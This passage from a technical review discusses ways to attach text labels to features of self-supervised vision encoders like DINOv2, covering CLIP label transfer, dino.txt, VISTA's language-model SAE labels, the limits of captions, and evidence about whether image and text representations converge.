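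$$t \cdot W f(x) = (W^\top t) \cdot f(x)$$

so every label corresponds to some direction $W^\top t$ in the encoder without text, whether or not that encoder represents the concept. For "corridor", this direction is $0.1\,z_2$, the line feature again. The direction can also combine several features, which suits a label such as "Spider-Man".

In practice, the text labels worked poorly for digits. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the encoders may not represent what distinguishes one digit from another, since this is of little use on ImageNet. Alternatively, the encoders may represent digits well but the regression may fail to map them, because digits probably account for very little of the variation among ImageNet pictures. Training a linear probe on digits would distinguish these explanations. If the probe succeeded, refitting the map with pictures of digits might make the labels work.

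CLIP's labels for written words should likewise have no good match in DINOv2, which shows little sign of encoding what words mean. They could have one in DINOv3-H, where Gjølbye and colleagues found that the representations of written names point towards those of pictures of the things they name. A careful transfer would therefore mark a label as having no counterpart whenever no feature predicts it well on held-out pictures.

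### Training a text encoder for DINOv2

Training a new text encoder to match DINOv2 avoids the need for CLIP's image encoder. This matters for concepts that DINOv2 represents and captions mention but CLIP's image embedding has lost. *DINOv2 Meets Text* (Jose, Moutakanni and colleagues, 2024) introduced the original dino.txt, built for DINOv2. Like the DINOv3 version, it trains only the text encoder and the two added layers.

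CLIP's loss then compares each caption with a vector made of two halves,

$$g = \left[\, c' \,;\; \tfrac{1}{N}\textstyle\sum_i p_i' \,\right]$$

where $c'$ is the class token and the $p_i'$ are the $N$ patch tokens after the added layers. Each text embedding therefore also has two halves. To label a whole picture, dino.txt compares the full vectors. To label one patch, it compares the patch token with the half of the text embedding that training matched to the patch average. Each patch can thus have its own name, although no caption ever described a single patch.

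Jose and colleagues found that training only a text encoder gave unsatisfactory results on segmentation and on matching pictures with captions, so they also added layers on top of DINOv2. This makes DINOv2's own features harder to name, because the text matches the output of the added layers. Those layers could discard a feature for converging lines, or combine it with others into "railway". One could test this by strengthening the feature in DINOv2's output and seeing which text scores rise.

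The patch labels are also rather rough. Dutta, Banerjee and Rezatofighi (2026), in *dinov3.seg*, describe the patch tokens of the DINOv3 version as noisy and, like Zhu and colleagues, attribute the noise to the whole-image loss. They replace each patch token with a weighted combination of the original tokens, so that it can still be matched to text embeddings. They also compare each patch with both halves of the text embedding instead of one, which improved segmentation. But they trained their system on images with a category for every pixel, so its sharper labels no longer come from captions alone.

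Captions remain the main limit. Jose and colleagues show that captions in their collection include "click to enlarge", "~product.metadata.name~" and "Certified pre-owned 2018". They selected training pairs so that both the captions and the pictures covered a wide range of subjects. This can bring in more unusual pictures, but it can't fix captions that don't describe their pictures.

### Borrowing labels from a language model

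Language models offer another source of names. Researchers have trained SAEs on the activations of several language models and published a short description of each feature, typically written by another language model. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, used these descriptions to label patches. Their method, VISTA, connects a frozen image encoder to a frozen language model through a linear map, as LLaVA does, and trains only the map. The loss is

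$$L = L_{\text{text}} + \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{l \in M} \lVert \text{SAE}_l(v_l) - v_l \rVert^2$$

where $L_{\text{text}}$ measures how well the language model predicts captions and answers, $v_l$ is a visual token in layer $l$ of the language model, and $M$ is a set of layers. The second term trains the map to produce tokens that an SAE trained only on text can reconstruct. Without it, the tokens may be useful to the language model but activate the SAE's features in a way that makes their descriptions meaningless.

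For each picture, Kravets and colleagues took the three most active text features in a layer and asked another language model whether at least one of their descriptions fitted something in the picture. For DINOv2 with the language model Gemma-2-2B, the added term roughly tripled the share of pictures that passed, averaged over layers. The test is lenient, since only one of the three descriptions has to fit, and it can fit anything in the picture.

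For labels that named a visible object, they also checked whether the most active patch lay inside the box around that object. With Gemma-2-2B as the language model, it did for 92.7% of labels for DINOv2, 70.2% for I-JEPA (another self-supervised encoder) and 20.1% for CLIP. A random patch will often fall inside the box of a large object, so CLIP's result may be close to chance. CLIP did better with larger language models but stayed well behind DINOv2.

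The strongest evidence comes from changing the labelled features. The team chose 100 photographs, subtracted a text feature such as "cat" from the patches that showed the object, and had the language model describe each photograph again. Another language model judged the descriptions.

| DINOv2 with VISTA | Full success | New details invented | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove an object, with the SAE term | 47 | 49 | 4 |
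| Remove an object, without it | 10 | 2 | 88 |
| Replace an object, with the SAE term | 59 | 28 | 13 |
| Replace an object, without it | 3 | 0 | 97 |

With the SAE term, the features clearly do roughly what their descriptions suggest. But they are features of the language model, taken after it has already processed the visual tokens. So the result shows that the language model treats a patch as showing a cat, but DINOv2 may not have a single feature for cats.

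Kravets and colleagues acknowledge that the SAE can only label concepts it has a feature for, and that a rare concept may activate a broader feature. The training could make this worse because it pushes the map to discard whatever the text SAE can't reconstruct. A DINOv2 feature for surfaces that slope away from the camera might be labeled "building" or get no label at all.

### What captions leave unnamed

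All these methods learn to connect pictures with words from captions or similar text, directly or through CLIP, so a concept that captions rarely mention is hard to label even if English has a word for it. For example, English has "vanishing point", and a language model may well have a feature for it, but people who post a photograph of a railway seldom write that its lines converge. The training pairs therefore do little to teach a text encoder to place "vanishing point" near DINOv2's line features. The same problem probably affects DINOv2's features for parts of solid shapes.

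Other features may have no short name, such as the joint between two bicycle tubes in Shahgir and colleagues' matching task. A label for such a joint would have to be a description, and CLIP's text encoder is not very reliable with descriptions that depend on how things are arranged.

For geometric features, measurements might work better than captions. Researchers could collect pictures with known depth and surface orientation and test whether a feature's activation varies with a measurement such as the angle between the surface and the camera. A label like "surfaces that slope away by 30° to 60°" would be less convenient than "roof", but it would show where the feature stops responding. Like a probe, this test requires someone to guess which measurement matters.

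### Do encoders converge on the same concepts?

Label transfer would be safer if all good encoders ended up representing the world in the same way. The *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that networks' representations become more alike as the networks grow and learn from more data, even if one learns from pictures and another from text. The representations would eventually converge on a model of the reality behind both the pictures and the text.

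The evidence comes largely from comparing neighbours. Take $n$ pictures with captions, and find each picture's $k$ nearest neighbours in an image encoder and its caption's $k$ nearest neighbours in a language model. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_k^{\text{image}}(i) \cap N_k^{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}$$

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pairs from Wikipedia and $k = 10$, and found that the score was higher for more capable language models. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA and got a score of 0.135. On average, the two lists shared 1.35 of their ten neighbours, compared with 0.1 expected by chance.

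They then searched for neighbours among 15 million pairs instead of 1,024, and the score fell to 0.008. With only 1,024 pairs, both models may pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. In the larger collection, DINOv2 can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Both choices are reasonable, but they don't match because the models group the cars differently.

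A score of 0.008 is still thousands of times higher than chance for a collection of this size, so the drop doesn't mean the agreement was an accident. Koepke and colleagues found that the score stayed stable when they kept $k$ at 1% of the collection. That is about ten pictures out of 1,024, but 150,000 out of 15 million, enough for a broad category such as cars. They conclude that image and text models share coarse categories but arrange the members of each category differently. Stronger language models and richer captions didn't close the gap.

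*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports a similar drop on photographs from COCO. With $k = 10$, the median score for 15 pairs of image and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the collection grew from 256 to 16,384 pictures. The paper treats the collection's size as setting the scale of the comparison, so a score means little without that size.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger models can also seem more alike even if they aren't. Some measures, which compare all the distances between pictures at once, give unrelated representations higher scores when the vectors have more dimensions. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, which favours deep networks because they have more pairs to choose from.

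Their correction shuffles the pairing between pictures and captions many times and repeats the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers. If $\tau$ is a score that shuffled pairs rarely exceed, the corrected score is 0 below $\tau$ and otherwise

$$s' = \frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau}$$

After this correction, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared for the global measures. Pictures still had similar neighbours across models, but the distances between those neighbours differed. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) likewise reports that agreement weakens as the measure requires distances to match more closely.

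Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. Koepke and colleagues respond that ten neighbours among about 1,000 pictures aren't very local, so the agreement that remains after the correction is on coarse categories. This seems right, and the two sets of results are compatible because shuffling tests whether agreement exceeds chance, while enlarging the collection tests how fine the agreement is.

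This kind of agreement supports labels for broad groups of pictures, such as "car" or "bird". It gives little support to a label for one make of car or one viewing angle, and even less to a label for a single feature. In the example with $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$, if $z_1$ varied much more than the other two, it would determine nearly all the neighbours. The encoders would then agree almost perfectly, even though the label "corridor" was still on the wrong feature.

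Low agreement doesn't rule out a good label either. Two encoders could both represent a car's pose and its make, with one giving more weight to the pose and the other to the make. Their nearest neighbours would differ, but a linear map could correct the weights and transfer both labels accurately. The scores above also compare image encoders with language models. DINOv2 and CLIP both learn from pictures and may agree at a finer scale, so a neighbour test between the two on millions of pictures would be better evidence about labels transferred from CLIP.
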